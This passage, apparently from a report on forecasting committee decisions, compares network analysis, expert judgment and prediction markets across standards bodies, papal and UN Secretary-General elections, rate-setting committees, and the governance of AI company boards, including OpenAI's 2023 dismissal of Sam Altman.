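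Delegates seldom vote purely for themselves. In most standards bodies the members are firms, which mostly send engineers (Dokko, Nigam and Rosenkopf 2012, *Keeping steady as she goes*). In some international bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization's AI standards committee, each member country has one vote. A forecaster should therefore usually look at ties between employers or countries before friendships between delegates. The IETF is a partial exception, since its participants officially speak for themselves.

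A firm can gain from delay even when every firm wants a standard. Suppose a firm gains 10 from a standard built on a rival's design and 16 from one built on its own, and loses 1 for each further round of argument. If holding out for another round gives it a one in four chance of getting its own design adopted, its expected gain of 1.5 exceeds the loss of 1, so it waits. In a committee of ten, the members together lose 10 in that round, and if the designs are equally good, the group gains nothing in return.

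*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) models how members bargain over a standard. In each round the members improve their designs, and whoever has the best one offers concessions to win the others over. The others accept only if they would do at least as well as by waiting. Some delay is useful because the technology improves, but delays become too long when winning brings large private benefits and concessions are an inefficient way to compensate the losers.

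### Votes on computer interfaces

Ranganathan and Rosenkopf (2014), in *Do Ties Really Bind?*, tested whether business ties between firms predict which firms hold out. They collected all 9,120 votes that 135 firms cast on 241 ballots from 1994 to 2008 in three INCITS subcommittees, which write the standards for connecting disks and other devices to computers. They scored each vote as 0 for "yes", 1 for "abstain", 2 for "yes with comments" and 3 for "no". The average score of 0.44 and the reported spread imply that firms gave something other than a plain "yes" in roughly 25% to 30% of votes.

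The networks come from news of alliances between member firms over the previous five years. Each alliance was classified from its announcement as a knowledge tie or a commercial tie. A knowledge tie is an agreement to develop new technology, such as IBM's alliance with Siemens and Toshiba to design a new generation of memory chips. A commercial tie is an agreement to sell or combine existing products, as when Seagate packaged its disk drives with Adaptec's controllers. About 38% of the ties were knowledge ties, and the rest were commercial. A firm's centrality in each network was its degree, with repeated alliances between the same two firms counting more.

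Ranganathan and Rosenkopf expected a firm's centrality in joint research and its centrality in commercial deals to have opposite effects on its support for a standard. A committee tends to build its standard on technology that many members already use, so a firm at the center of joint research will probably find the result easy to adopt. A firm with many commercial deals has already paid to make its products work with other companies' products. A standard gives everyone the same advantage, so this firm has a reason to delay it.

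The votes fit both predictions. The table gives each effect on the odds that a firm votes anything other than a plain "yes". It also includes attendance at meetings of the working group behind the ballot, which Ranganathan and Rosenkopf used as a control.

| Predictor | Odds multiplied by, per unit | Odds multiplied by, per standard deviation | A 25% chance becomes, per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
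| Knowledge centrality | 0.59 | 0.76 | 20% |
| Commercial centrality | 1.85 | 1.60 | 35% |
| Working group attendance | 1.14 | 1.64 | 35% |

Firms with many commercial ties and few knowledge ties were the most likely opponents. Firms one standard deviation above average in commercial centrality and one below in knowledge centrality were about three times as likely to withhold a plain "yes" as firms with the opposite profile. The separate effects of the two centralities account for nearly all of that gap. The interaction between them is statistically significant but looks small. Its coefficient is −0.04, so at face value an extra unit of knowledge centrality weakens the commercial effect by about 4%.

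Ranganathan and Rosenkopf got weaker results from a cruder analysis that split firms into high and low on each measure. Firms with high commercial and low knowledge centrality had about 20% higher odds of withholding a plain "yes" than the rest, and firms with the opposite profile had about 22% lower odds. Firms high on both or low on both showed no detectable difference.

### Central in what?

When Ranganathan and Rosenkopf merged all the alliances into a single network, centrality had no significant effect on votes, because the two types of tie had opposite effects that canceled out. A forecaster who looked only at how well connected a firm was would have missed both effects. The cardinals' network also merged different kinds of tie, combining committee seats with consecrations.

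The model has a separate term for each firm, which absorbs how often that firm usually objects. The knowledge effect therefore means that a firm objected less in years when it was more central in the knowledge network than it usually was. Without any adjustment, firms with high knowledge centrality opposed slightly more than others, with a correlation of 0.09, partly because the same firms tend to be central in both networks. As with well-connected directors on Chinese boards, the effect appears only after adjustment, so ranking the firms by centrality would not reveal it.

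The data were available before the votes, since the alliances were public and Ranganathan and Rosenkopf used each firm's position from the year before the ballot. The direction of the effects was harder to foresee. Earlier research had treated commercial alliances mostly as a resource that helps firms adapt to new technology, which would suggest that well-connected firms have less to fear from a standard. The argument that these firms would resist a standard is sensible, but it was published six years after the last vote in the data.

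Ranganathan and Rosenkopf estimated the sizes of the effects from all 14 years at once, so each prediction relies partly on later votes. They checked that the results held without the last few years, but they did not fit the model on early ballots and test its predictions on later ones. That test would be feasible with about 17 ballots a year.

The three network terms improved the model only slightly, even on the votes used to fit it, lowering its average log score from 0.783 to 0.781 (lower is better). Adding a separate term for each ballot, to capture how contentious it was, lowered the score to 0.732. Some of that gain comes simply from adding more than 200 terms, and nobody can estimate a ballot's term before the votes are in. Still, the comparison suggests that forecasters would gain more from predicting which ballots will be controversial than from refining the networks.

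Attendance data is also easier to collect than alliance data, because the committees' minutes list who came, while building the alliance networks required classifying thousands of announcements. The effect of attendance also makes the votes harder to interpret. Firms that send engineers to every meeting may object more because they have read the draft closely and found mistakes. Ranganathan and Rosenkopf treat anything short of a plain "yes" as opposition, but some of these votes may have come from firms that wanted the standard to work.

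### Predicting delay at the IETF

Simcoe studied how long standards take, using drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was turning from an academic project into a business. For each draft he calculated what he calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of company email addresses on the working group's mailing list over the year before the draft arrived.

Commercial groups might be slow because they work on harder problems. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing, such as advice on how to implement a protocol. Both go through the same review, but firms have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. Standards took an average of 774 days, compared with 595 for the other documents.

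Each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time standards took, relative to the other documents. Company participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight months of delay. When Simcoe compared only drafts from the same working group, the figure fell to 5.4 days per point. Standards with academic or nonprofit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because these authors had less to offer companies in return for agreement.

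The 7.8-day figure is too large for forecasting when a standard will be published. It measures how much the gap between standards and unendorsed documents widened, which happened partly because unendorsed documents came out slightly faster as company participation rose. For standards alone, Simcoe found 4.2 extra days per point, or about four months for a 30-point rise. Four months is therefore the better forecast of the delay, though eight months is the better estimate of the harm done by commercial conflict.

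The measure shows how much is at stake for the participants. A forecaster can calculate it on the day a draft appears, without knowing who is allied with whom. But Simcoe estimated the effect from past drafts and did not use it to forecast the timing of new ones.

### Which drafts succeed

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, but a working group must normally adopt it before it can become a standard. Working groups adopt about 20% of drafts, and about 75% of those are eventually published. Adoption is therefore harder to forecast than publication. *The Web We Weave*, by Khare, Karan and colleagues, tried to predict adoption from draft authors' positions in the email network.

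They collected 2.1 million messages from 2000 to 2019 and counted two people as tied if one had replied to the other on a public list. They then calculated each draft author's betweenness centrality over the five years before the draft arrived. The prediction data covered 11,632 drafts, of which 17% were adopted.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Number of emails the authors sent | 0.632 |
| Number of mailing lists the authors used | 0.634 |
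| Authors' betweenness centrality | 0.655 |
| Everything except the text of emails | 0.692 |
| Everything, including the text of emails | 0.744 |

Centrality does clearly better than guessing, which scores 0.5, but only slightly better than counting emails. The best model's reported precision and recall imply that a little over a third of the drafts it picked were adopted, about twice the share among all drafts, and that it missed more than 40% of the successful ones. Drafts with an author from Cisco or AT&T did better than otherwise similar drafts, and those with an author from China Mobile did worse.

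The score of 0.692 is a fairer guide to forecasting than 0.744. The text came from any email that mentioned the draft or was part of a discussion about it, and Khare and colleagues do not say they excluded messages sent after the working group had decided. They also held back 20% of the drafts for testing but do not describe the split as chronological, so the model may have learned from later drafts and been tested on earlier ones. The study shows that authors' positions carry some information about adoption, but it doesn't test how well anyone could have forecast next year's drafts.

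Centrality may not cause success. Khare and colleagues found that 87.5% of working group chairs were among the top 20% of participants by email centrality in the year before they first became chairs. Well-connected authors are therefore often experienced people who know what a group will accept, and some of them may, as chairs, be judging whether consensus exists.

Newer research describes these networks in more detail but doesn't predict outcomes. Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Decades of IETF Affiliations*, traced 73,764 people from 6,940 organizations and found that the number of organizations is stable while the number of individuals is falling. Ramirez (2025), in *Behind the drafts*, examines email discussions of drafts to try to explain why the IETF publishes fewer documents than it used to. IETF (2025) counted 3,274 new drafts and 208 published documents for the year.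 Those figures don't give a success rate, because publication takes years, but they are a reason to check whether the older base rates still hold.

Standards committees can also move their discussions off email. Sodestream's *How Well Woven is the Web?* (2026) compares the IETF with the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages, and finds that the consortium has almost entirely replaced its mailing lists with GitHub, a site for collaborating on software. A model based on the consortium's emails would now miss most of its discussions.

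Mobile-phone standards come from the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which companies join through national or regional standards organizations. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) describes how companies drive the work by submitting technical contributions. Simcoe cites a 2008 study by the economist Aija Leiponen, which found that a firm's position in an alliance network was correlated with the success of its proposals to a standards body. This supports the idea that company ties matter beyond INCITS, but a forecaster can't tell from a correlation across past proposals how often the better-connected firm will win.

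The IETF research would be difficult to repeat on 3GPP. Perkins, Castro and colleagues (2026) report in *Analysing Internet Standards Data* that outsiders generally can't see 3GPP's working documents, contributions or meeting records. They also warn that influence, informal bargaining and the use of power are extremely hard to infer from who writes to whom, and that interviews with participants may reveal more. Several of these researchers know the email data well, having also worked on *The Web We Weave*.

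### Models against insiders

Nobody seems to have compared any of these models with the judgment of committee insiders. Khare and colleagues compared theirs only with a rule that always predicts rejection, while Ranganathan and Rosenkopf, and separately Simcoe, sought to explain past behavior rather than forecast decisions. An experienced participant who reads a new draft might easily beat an AUC of 0.692, since the model without the text has no information about the proposal's quality.

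The IETF would be a good place to test a model's forecasts against those of participants. Whenever a new draft appears, researchers could ask several regular participants for the probability of adoption within a year, record the model's forecast on the same day, and compare the log scores. With thousands of drafts a year, they would have useful results within a year or two. They would have to exclude the chair of the group considering each draft, who helps decide the outcome and so has an unfair advantage in predicting it. The test would be harder at INCITS, since its members may not discuss how they are going to vote.

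## Experts and prediction markets, and how to combine them with network evidence

Nobody seems to run a betting market on internet drafts, so comparing a model with insiders would mean recruiting them. Better-known bodies often have a public market price. How far to trust it depends on who is trading and what they could know.

### When a price deserves trust

In *Why didn't anyone predict the American pope?*, the election forecaster Nate Silver judges prediction markets by six questions. He asks how much money is at stake, whether the typical trader knows the subject, and whether professionals have enough capital to correct a wrong price. He also asks whether statistical models can handle the problem, whether the event recurs often enough for traders to learn from mistakes, and whether anyone has local or inside knowledge. Silver, who consults for Polymarket, thinks markets work best on election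 nights, when traders race to interpret partial counts. He thinks markets on papal elections do poorly on nearly all six questions.

Elections also supply the best long record of prediction markets. Vincent reports in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* that a University of Iowa market, which limited each trader's stake to $500, beat the polls 74% of the time for 13 candidacies between 1988 and 2004. Vincent, who directs journalism and media ethics at a Santa Clara University ethics center, warns that researchers have barely tested Kalshi and Polymarket on subjects other than elections.

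Money alone doesn't make a market accurate. According to Silver, traders bet about $30 million on the 2025 conclave on Polymarket and still gave Prevost almost no chance. A study by researchers at London Business School and Yale, cited by Vincent, helps explain why. Across 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion in trades, it found that 3% of traders accounted for most of the price movement toward the right answer. If that is typical, a market on a small body needs a few informed traders. The conclave market may have lacked them, because the cardinals were sequestered and few bettors had ever met one.

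Without informed traders, prices mostly reflect press coverage. Newspapers name a few favorites, traders buy them, and newspapers then cite the prices as evidence that those candidates are the favorites. Silver thinks there were reasonable but weak grounds for initially rating Pietro Parolin and Luis Antonio Tagle above Prevost, and that repetition then made people more confident in that ranking. A few days before the vote, the economist Leighton Vaughan Williams said the odds probably reflected media attention and public profile, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Some traders had weaker reasons for their bets. One Kalshi user advised others to bet on "the pizza dude", meaning Pierbattista Pizzaballa, who received almost no votes.

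The earlier record is mixed too. Joseph Ratzinger became the betting favorite before he won in 2005, but in 2013 British bookmakers gave the eventual winner, Jorge Bergoglio, less than a 4% chance.

Because these sources repeat one another, the same name at the top of the newspapers' lists, the experts' lists and the market may reflect a single opinion. Their agreement should add little confidence unless one of them had separate information.

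Prediction markets do worst when one or two people make the decision privately. Vincent gives two examples from 2005, when traders wrongly thought it more likely than not that prosecutors would indict Karl Rove, an adviser to President George W. Bush, and that John Roberts would not join the Supreme Court. Traders also misjudged Xi Jinping's choice of colleagues, which was the same kind of decision.

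### Interest-rate decisions

The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee is close to ideal for a market. It meets often, its members hint at their votes in speeches, and the inflation and employment figures they respond to are public. Banks and funds trade futures contracts tied to the Fed's interest rate because the committee's decisions affect almost everything else they own. Professionals therefore have the capital and the motive to correct a wrong price.

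Frequent meetings also let outsiders test the accuracy of market prices. Based on meetings since 2000, a forecaster with no other information would give "hold" a 66% chance each time. A market that always gave 90% to either "hold" or "change" and was right 90% of the time would have an average log score of 0.33, against 0.64 for the base rate (lower is better). Its advantage would be two standard errors above zero after about 17 meetings, or two years. A similar calculation for a forecaster of four-way papal elections gave 64 conclaves.

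Counting correct predictions is a poor way to judge a prediction market on a committee's decisions, because most decisions are easy to predict. By the eve of a meeting, the price mostly reflects what officials have already signaled. The price a month or two earlier is a better test, especially for meetings at which the committee changed course.

Ties probably add little to a market like this, since even simulating the members' discussions didn't improve forecasts. Membership might matter more for forecasting rates two years ahead, because traders can't yet know the state of the economy but can often work out whose terms will have ended.

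### The race for UN Secretary-General

The choice of a successor to António Guterres, whose term as UN Secretary-General ends on December 31, 2026, has been much harder to forecast. The 15-member Security Council recommends a candidate, and the General Assembly then makes the appointment. To be recommended, a candidate needs at least nine Council votes and no veto from the five permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. In May the Council agreed how it would hold straw polls, according to Security Council Report's *First Security Council Straw Poll on UN Secretary-General Candidates* (2026). Members secretly mark each name "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In some rounds the permanent members use ballots of a different color, which shows how many of them oppose each candidate but not which ones.

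The vote totals leak, so the public can follow the race, unlike a conclave. The table compares the leaked votes with two sets of market prices. "Blocks" are permanent members who discouraged the candidate.

| Date (2026) | Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early June, Kalshi price | 41% | 56% | Not yet nominated | Not yet nominated |
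| July 30, first poll | 10 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes | Not yet nominated |
| October 16, sixth poll | 9 votes, 2 blocks | 8 votes, 2 blocks | 8 votes, 2 blocks | Not yet nominated |
| October 30, seventh poll | 11 votes | 9 votes | 8 votes | 7 votes |
| November 20, ninth poll | 10 votes, 2 blocks | 8 votes, 3 blocks | 6 votes, 2 blocks | 7 votes, 3 blocks |
| November 30, tenth poll | 11 votes, 2 blocks | 7 votes, 3 blocks | 8 votes, 2 blocks | 8 votes, 1 block |
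| Early December, Polymarket price | 24% | 6.3% | 5.1% | 54% |

The June prices come from Solflare's *Who will be the next UN Secretary-General?*, which displays Kalshi's contract. Experts at the time agreed with the market about Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency. Lowy Institute's *Caution over vision* called him the longtime leading candidate. Once the Council voted, diplomats told Reuters that he was third, according to The Straits Times' *Informal poll shows Costa Rica’s Rebeca Grynspan ahead in race* (2026).

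The Lowy article also reported that UN insiders expected more candidates to enter soon. That turned out to be the more useful forecast, as Nusseibeh entered in October. The June prices for Grossi, Grynspan and Michelle Bachelet, who later withdrew, already added up to 105%, which left no room for a newcomer.

The post of UN Secretary-General rotates among the world's regions by custom. On September 21, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* described a strong possibility that the choice would come from Latin America or the Caribbean, which would exclude Nusseibeh. After the October 16 poll, the UN journalist Mark Leon Goldberg (2026), in *It's Now a Three-Way Race for UN Secretary-General*, described a very close contest between Grynspan, Grossi and Rodrigues-Birkett. Two weeks later, Goldberg (2026), in *A Clear Frontrunner, But No Clear Winner*, put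 Grynspan clearly ahead and judged Nusseibeh far from being the frontrunner. Massoud (2026), in *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution in race*, reported that the ninth poll did not resolve the race and that the US ambassador called on candidates without enough support to step aside.

In the tenth poll, Nusseibeh's blocks fell from three to one. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) still called Grynspan the leader because she had the most votes, but traders made Nusseibeh the favorite, at more than twice Grynspan's price.

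The veto makes the traders' view reasonable. Suppose each permanent member who opposes a candidate has a 30% chance of giving way. Grynspan needs two to give way, which has a 9% chance if they decide independently. Nusseibeh needs one to give way and also needs a ninth vote. If she has a 60% chance of getting that vote, her overall chance is 18%, twice Grynspan's. But if Grynspan's two opponents are acting together, one bargain could win over both, and her chance would be 30%. The straw polls show how many permanent members object, but not whether their objections are linked. Knowledge of ties between governments could therefore improve a forecast, although nobody seems to have published a network forecast of this race.

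The market is also tiny. Saxafi Media (2026), in *Somaliland-backed Lana Nusseibeh Leads UN Secretary-General Prediction Market as Race Tightens*, put total trading on Polymarket at about $292,620 since April, around 1% of what traders staked there on who would become pope. A few determined supporters could move its prices. There is no sign that any did, but the headline shows how a candidate's supporters can use a price as campaign news.

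Grossi's fall from 56% to about 6% doesn't prove that the June market was wrong. Even a price that always gave exactly the right odds would fall from 56% to 6% at some point about 47% of the time. Such a price must eventually reach either 6% or 100%, and a 47% chance of reaching 6% and a 53% chance of reaching 100% average out to 56%. The two prices also come from different exchanges.

On December 4 the Council still had not agreed on a candidate, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), so nobody can score the forecasts yet. The early-December prices will have a log score of 0.62 if Nusseibeh wins and 1.43 if Grynspan wins.

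A long deadlock would complicate the scoring. Kalshi's contract on Grossi pays only if he is confirmed before January 5, 2027. If there is a 20% chance that the Council will still be deadlocked then, a candidate with a 50% chance of eventually winning should trade at about 40 cents, which understates the candidate's chance of getting the job.

### Traders who know the answer

Kalshi bars people from trading on the UN contract if they have non-public information important enough to matter to other traders. It also bars employees of the news organizations whose reports settle the contract. The rule is fair to other traders, but it excludes people who could make the price more accurate. For example, the Council president gives the results of each straw poll to the governments that nominated the candidates, so some diplomats know them before the public does. If these diplomats obey the rule,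 the price will reflect the results only after they leak.

Papal betting raised the same problem more than four centuries ago. According to the article in To Vima, Romans of all ranks bet on conclaves in the 16th century, and the betting fed rumors that often revealed the cardinals' secret dealings to the public. Brokers also spread false rumors to move the odds. In 1591 Pope Gregory XIV banned the betting on pain of excommunication.

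Vincent lists modern cases in which people were suspected of insider trading or prosecuted for it, including bets on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and on war with Iran. The news organization ProPublica has barred its journalists from prediction markets. Most European countries treat these markets as gambling, and many block them. In the United States, over a dozen states have sued on the same grounds, but the federal futures regulator has sided with the exchanges.

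Markets on small bodies carry a further risk, because an insider may be able to cause the outcome as well as know it. One permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate. A diplomat who had bet against that candidate would profit from the veto, and the market's forecast would look accurate.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a trade is based on inside information or rumor. Before the conclave, Cardinal Peter Turkson's price on Polymarket jumped from 7% to 17% within a week for no known reason. A forecaster who assumed that somebody had inside information would have raised their estimate of Turkson's chances, but the price had fallen back by the time Soda and colleagues recorded it, and he didn't win. A price jump is stronger evidence on the eve of an announcement, when more people know the decision, than weeks before.

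An organization could instead run a private market among its own people. The Lowy Institute article that objects to market forecasts describes two obstacles to doing this in intelligence agencies. Analysts would have to trade on questions that conflict with their secrecy rules, and they couldn't use real money, although markets on subjects other than sport are more accurate with it. A committee would have a third problem, because members who bet on their own decision would gain a stake in it.

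### Adding a network ranking to a price

The conclave shows how much a network ranking can add to a market price. Prevost, Tagle and Anders Arborelius each topped one of the three lists that *Corriere della Sera* printed. Suppose a forecaster believed, before the vote, that one of the three list leaders wins a third of the time. The simplest way to use that belief is to raise the three men's combined chance to a third, divide it among them in proportion to their prices, and shrink everyone else's chances to fit:

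new chance of a list leader = h × price / P

new chance of anyone else = (1 − h) × price / (1 − P)

Here h is the believed success rate, one third, and P is the list leaders' combined price. Tagle's and Prevost's prices on Polymarket add up to 20.8%, so P was at least that. (Soda and colleagues give no price for Arborelius. Any price for him would make P larger and the other two men's gains smaller.)

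The table compares that forecast with the market alone, and with forecasts that rely on a single list.

| Forecast | Prevost | Tagle | Parolin | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market alone | 1.15% | 19.65% | 25.5% | 4.47 |
| A third for the three list leaders together | 1.8% | 31.5% | 21.5% | 4.0 |
| A third for the status leader (Prevost) | 33.3% | 13.3% | 17.2% | 1.10 |
| A third for the coalition leader (Tagle) | 0.95% | 33.3% | 21.2% | 4.65 |

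Using all three lists barely raises Prevost's probability. It stays under 2%, and Tagle remains 17 times as likely, because the lists give no reason to prefer one leader to another and traders strongly prefer Tagle. With a success rate of one in five, the rate the discussion of the conclave assumed for a good method, the prices would hardly change, because traders already gave the three men a combined probability of about that much.

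Trusting the status list alone would have been far better. But Soda and colleagues didn't say beforehand which list to trust, and a forecaster who had picked the coalition list would have done worse than the market. A forecaster can therefore get the large gain only by choosing the right measure in advance.

The forecaster also has to set the success rate in advance. Giving the status leader a one-third probability worsens the log score by 0.39 whenever somebody else wins, and here it improved the score by 3.37. With changes of that size, it improves the average score only if such a leader wins more than about 10% of the time, and one election can't establish that.

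A success rate taken from past elections may also mislead because it ignores the betting price. If the status leader usually wins only when he is also the bookmakers' favorite, as Ratzinger was in 2005, the rate is little help in judging a leader priced at 1%. A forecaster needs to know how often status leaders win compared with what their prices implied. If past elections showed that ranking first in status multiplies a man's market odds by four, Prevost's chance would rise from 1.15% to 4.4%, for a log score of 3.1. That score is much better than the market's, and 4.4% is a much safer forecast than 33%.

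How far a forecaster adjusts a market price for network evidence should depend on the quality of the market. The Lowy article notes that American intelligence analysts must state their confidence in the evidence behind a probability. A market price comes with no such statement, so the forecaster has to judge the evidence behind it by asking Silver's questions. A network ranking can reasonably move the forecast a good deal from a price that mostly reflects newspaper profiles, but should hardly move it from a price on next month's interest rate.

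Experts may be most useful in choosing the measure, before the calculation starts. Lee's ranking of Chinese leaders, for example, depended on his judgment about which past promotions to learn from. In the UN race, someone who knows which governments act together could say whether two vetoes count as one obstacle or two. Experts can also report facts missing from committee lists, such as a candidate's plan to enter late. A forecaster should ask them for those facts before showing them the market price, to avoid counting press reports twice.

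### The three kinds of evidence, body by body

| Body | Network methods | Experts | Markets | Details in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclaves | One notable success, on one of three lists | Mostly missed the last two winners | Mostly missed the last two winners | The 2025 conclave as a test of network rankings |
| US Supreme Court | Strong on coalitions, but the block model needs the other votes | Worse than a simple model on outcomes in 2002, slightly better on votes | Good on the tariff case | Predicting judges' votes from past agreement |
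| Interest-rate committees | Simulated discussion added nothing | Officials signal many decisions themselves | Nearly ideal conditions | Simulating how votes shift from one ballot to the next, and this section |
| China's top leaders | Identified Xi's allies as a group, but not which would rise | Relied on customs that Xi broke; late leaks did better | Made the same mistake as the experts | Patronage ties and the selection of China's top leaders |
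| Company boards | Real but small effects, no advance forecasts | No scored forecasts | No scored forecasts | Directors' ties and decisions on corporate boards |
| Standards committees | Modest, no advance forecasts | No scored forecasts | No scored forecasts | Company ties and ballots in standards committees |
| UN Secretary-General | No published ranking | Expected late entrants, overrated Grossi | Overrated Grossi at first, then followed the vetoes; result pending | This section |

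## Forecasting decisions by the boards of AI companies

AI companies' boards meet in private and publish almost no votes, so a forecaster has no record of dissent like the one Chinese regulators collect. Regulators and investors have, however, pressed some of these companies to explain who controls them. A forecaster should read the resulting documents before mapping the members' relationships, because they show whose relationships matter.

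### Who appoints and removes the directors

OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and one for OpenAI Group, the company that sells ChatGPT. The Foundation controls the company. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would not oppose its restructuring. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, adds that shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but that shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

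According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company when the restructuring closed in October 2025. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. If votes are proportional to shares, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 90% of the shares that the Foundation doesn't own.

The Foundation's directors choose their fellow directors. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

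The overlap gives directors two ways to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who sits on both boards. On the company's board of nine, five of the eight other directors would have to agree. On the Foundation's board of 11, a majority is six. If Kolter and Christiano both agreed, they would need only four of the same eight, and this majority could then replace company directors until the company's board dismissed him. (The count assumes simple majorities and full attendance.)

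Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. According to *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for the sale, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the Trust elects the other four. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote.

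According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse the Trust's choice for one of the Trust's four seats and send the decision to a vote of employees. It can do the same if the Trust tries to remove the director in that seat without alleging misconduct. The founders' power is also limited, because if they can't form a majority among themselves, their share votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

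Vacancies can matter as much as the rules. When the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board in 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees were now a majority. By October one of the Trust's four seats was empty, leaving three Trust appointees and three other directors. loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing. loops also notes that the Trust's own agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check every rule.

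Founders hold voting control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares their arrangements with Anthropic's.

| Board | Who elects the directors | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own directors | Its own directors |
| OpenAI Group | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board, or two thirds of shareholder votes (within the yearly limit) |
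| Anthropic | The Trust elects four; a general vote that the founders control elects three | The Trust, for its four (with the check on one seat); normally the general vote, for the other three |
| Alphabet | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a majority of votes | Normally the same vote |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of votes | Normally the same vote |
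| SpaceX | Shareholders; Elon Musk has a majority of votes | Normally the same vote |

Directors at Meta and SpaceX keep their seats only as long as the founder wants them, so their ties to the founder are the ones to measure, just as ties to Xi Jinping are in China. At Alphabet, the relationship between Page and Brin matters most because neither has a majority alone. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only ones of these companies where people of roughly equal standing could decide by vote something the chief executive opposes.

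### OpenAI in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. What could a forecaster have learned the day before from the public record of the members' relationships?

| Director | Position | Recorded ties to other directors | Role in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Founded OpenAI with Brockman and Sutskever; ran the startup investor Y Combinator when it backed D'Angelo's company in 2014 | Lost his job and his seat |
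| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | Founded OpenAI with Altman and Sutskever | Excluded from the decision |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Founded OpenAI with Altman and Brockman; officiated at Brockman's wedding | Voted to dismiss |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Altman, through Y Combinator | Voted to dismiss |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at the Georgetown center CSET | Served with McCauley as an adviser to the Centre for the Governance of AI | Voted to dismiss |
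| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Served with Toner as an adviser to the same center | Voted to dismiss |

This produces five ties: three among the founders, one between Altman and D'Angelo, and one between Toner and McCauley. Altman comes first on every standard measure. His degree is 3, against 2 for Brockman and Sutskever and 1 for everyone else, and he is the only director with nonzero betweenness. With Altman's eigenvector score set to 1, Brockman and Sutskever score 0.85 and D'Angelo scores 0.46. Toner and McCauley score 0 because they have no tie to the other four.

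Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman, including both directors with zero scores. A forecaster who expected directors to side with the people they had ties to would have predicted four votes for Altman and two against, and would have been wrong about Sutskever and D'Angelo. Either of them could have prevented the dismissal by voting no, since it needed four votes.

Anyone drawing up the ties now knows the result and could find good reasons to revise them. A careful analyst might drop the tie between Altman and D'Angelo, for example, because it rests on an investment made nine years earlier. But the forecast would still have been wrong, even if D'Angelo had then counted as a sure vote for dismissal. Sutskever's ties would have placed him with his co-founders, and the predicted 3–3 split would have left Altman in place.

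Sutskever's case shows that a shared workplace is weak evidence of loyalty. He knew more about how Altman ran the company than the outside directors did, and his complaints came from that knowledge. Working at the company also gave him influence over the other directors, which he used against Altman.

A simpler count would have been more informative. Three other directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left the board earlier in 2023. If all three had stayed and backed Altman, the same four votes would have lost 5–4. Sutskever later testified, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He was making roughly the calculation a network forecaster would make, with much better information about who was friendly with whom.

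The departures were public, so a forecaster could have used them in time, but they would have supported only a small probability. Doubling the 3% yearly chance of dismissal from the earlier example of corporate boards to 6%, because the board had shrunk, would have improved the log score from 3.5 to 2.8 (lower is better), but a 6% forecast would not have prepared anyone for the announcement.

### Why the dismissal didn't last

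Altman returned to OpenAI within days of his dismissal. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the return to an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and notes that the dynamics of the dismissal are still disputed. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but it had no seat on the board and heard of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

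Sutskever changed sides on the Monday and signed the employees' letter. The other three remaining directors had not publicly changed their minds and were still a majority, but they gave way because the company might have had almost no staff left by the end of the week. A forecast based only on the directors' votes would have missed this reversal, even if it had every vote right.

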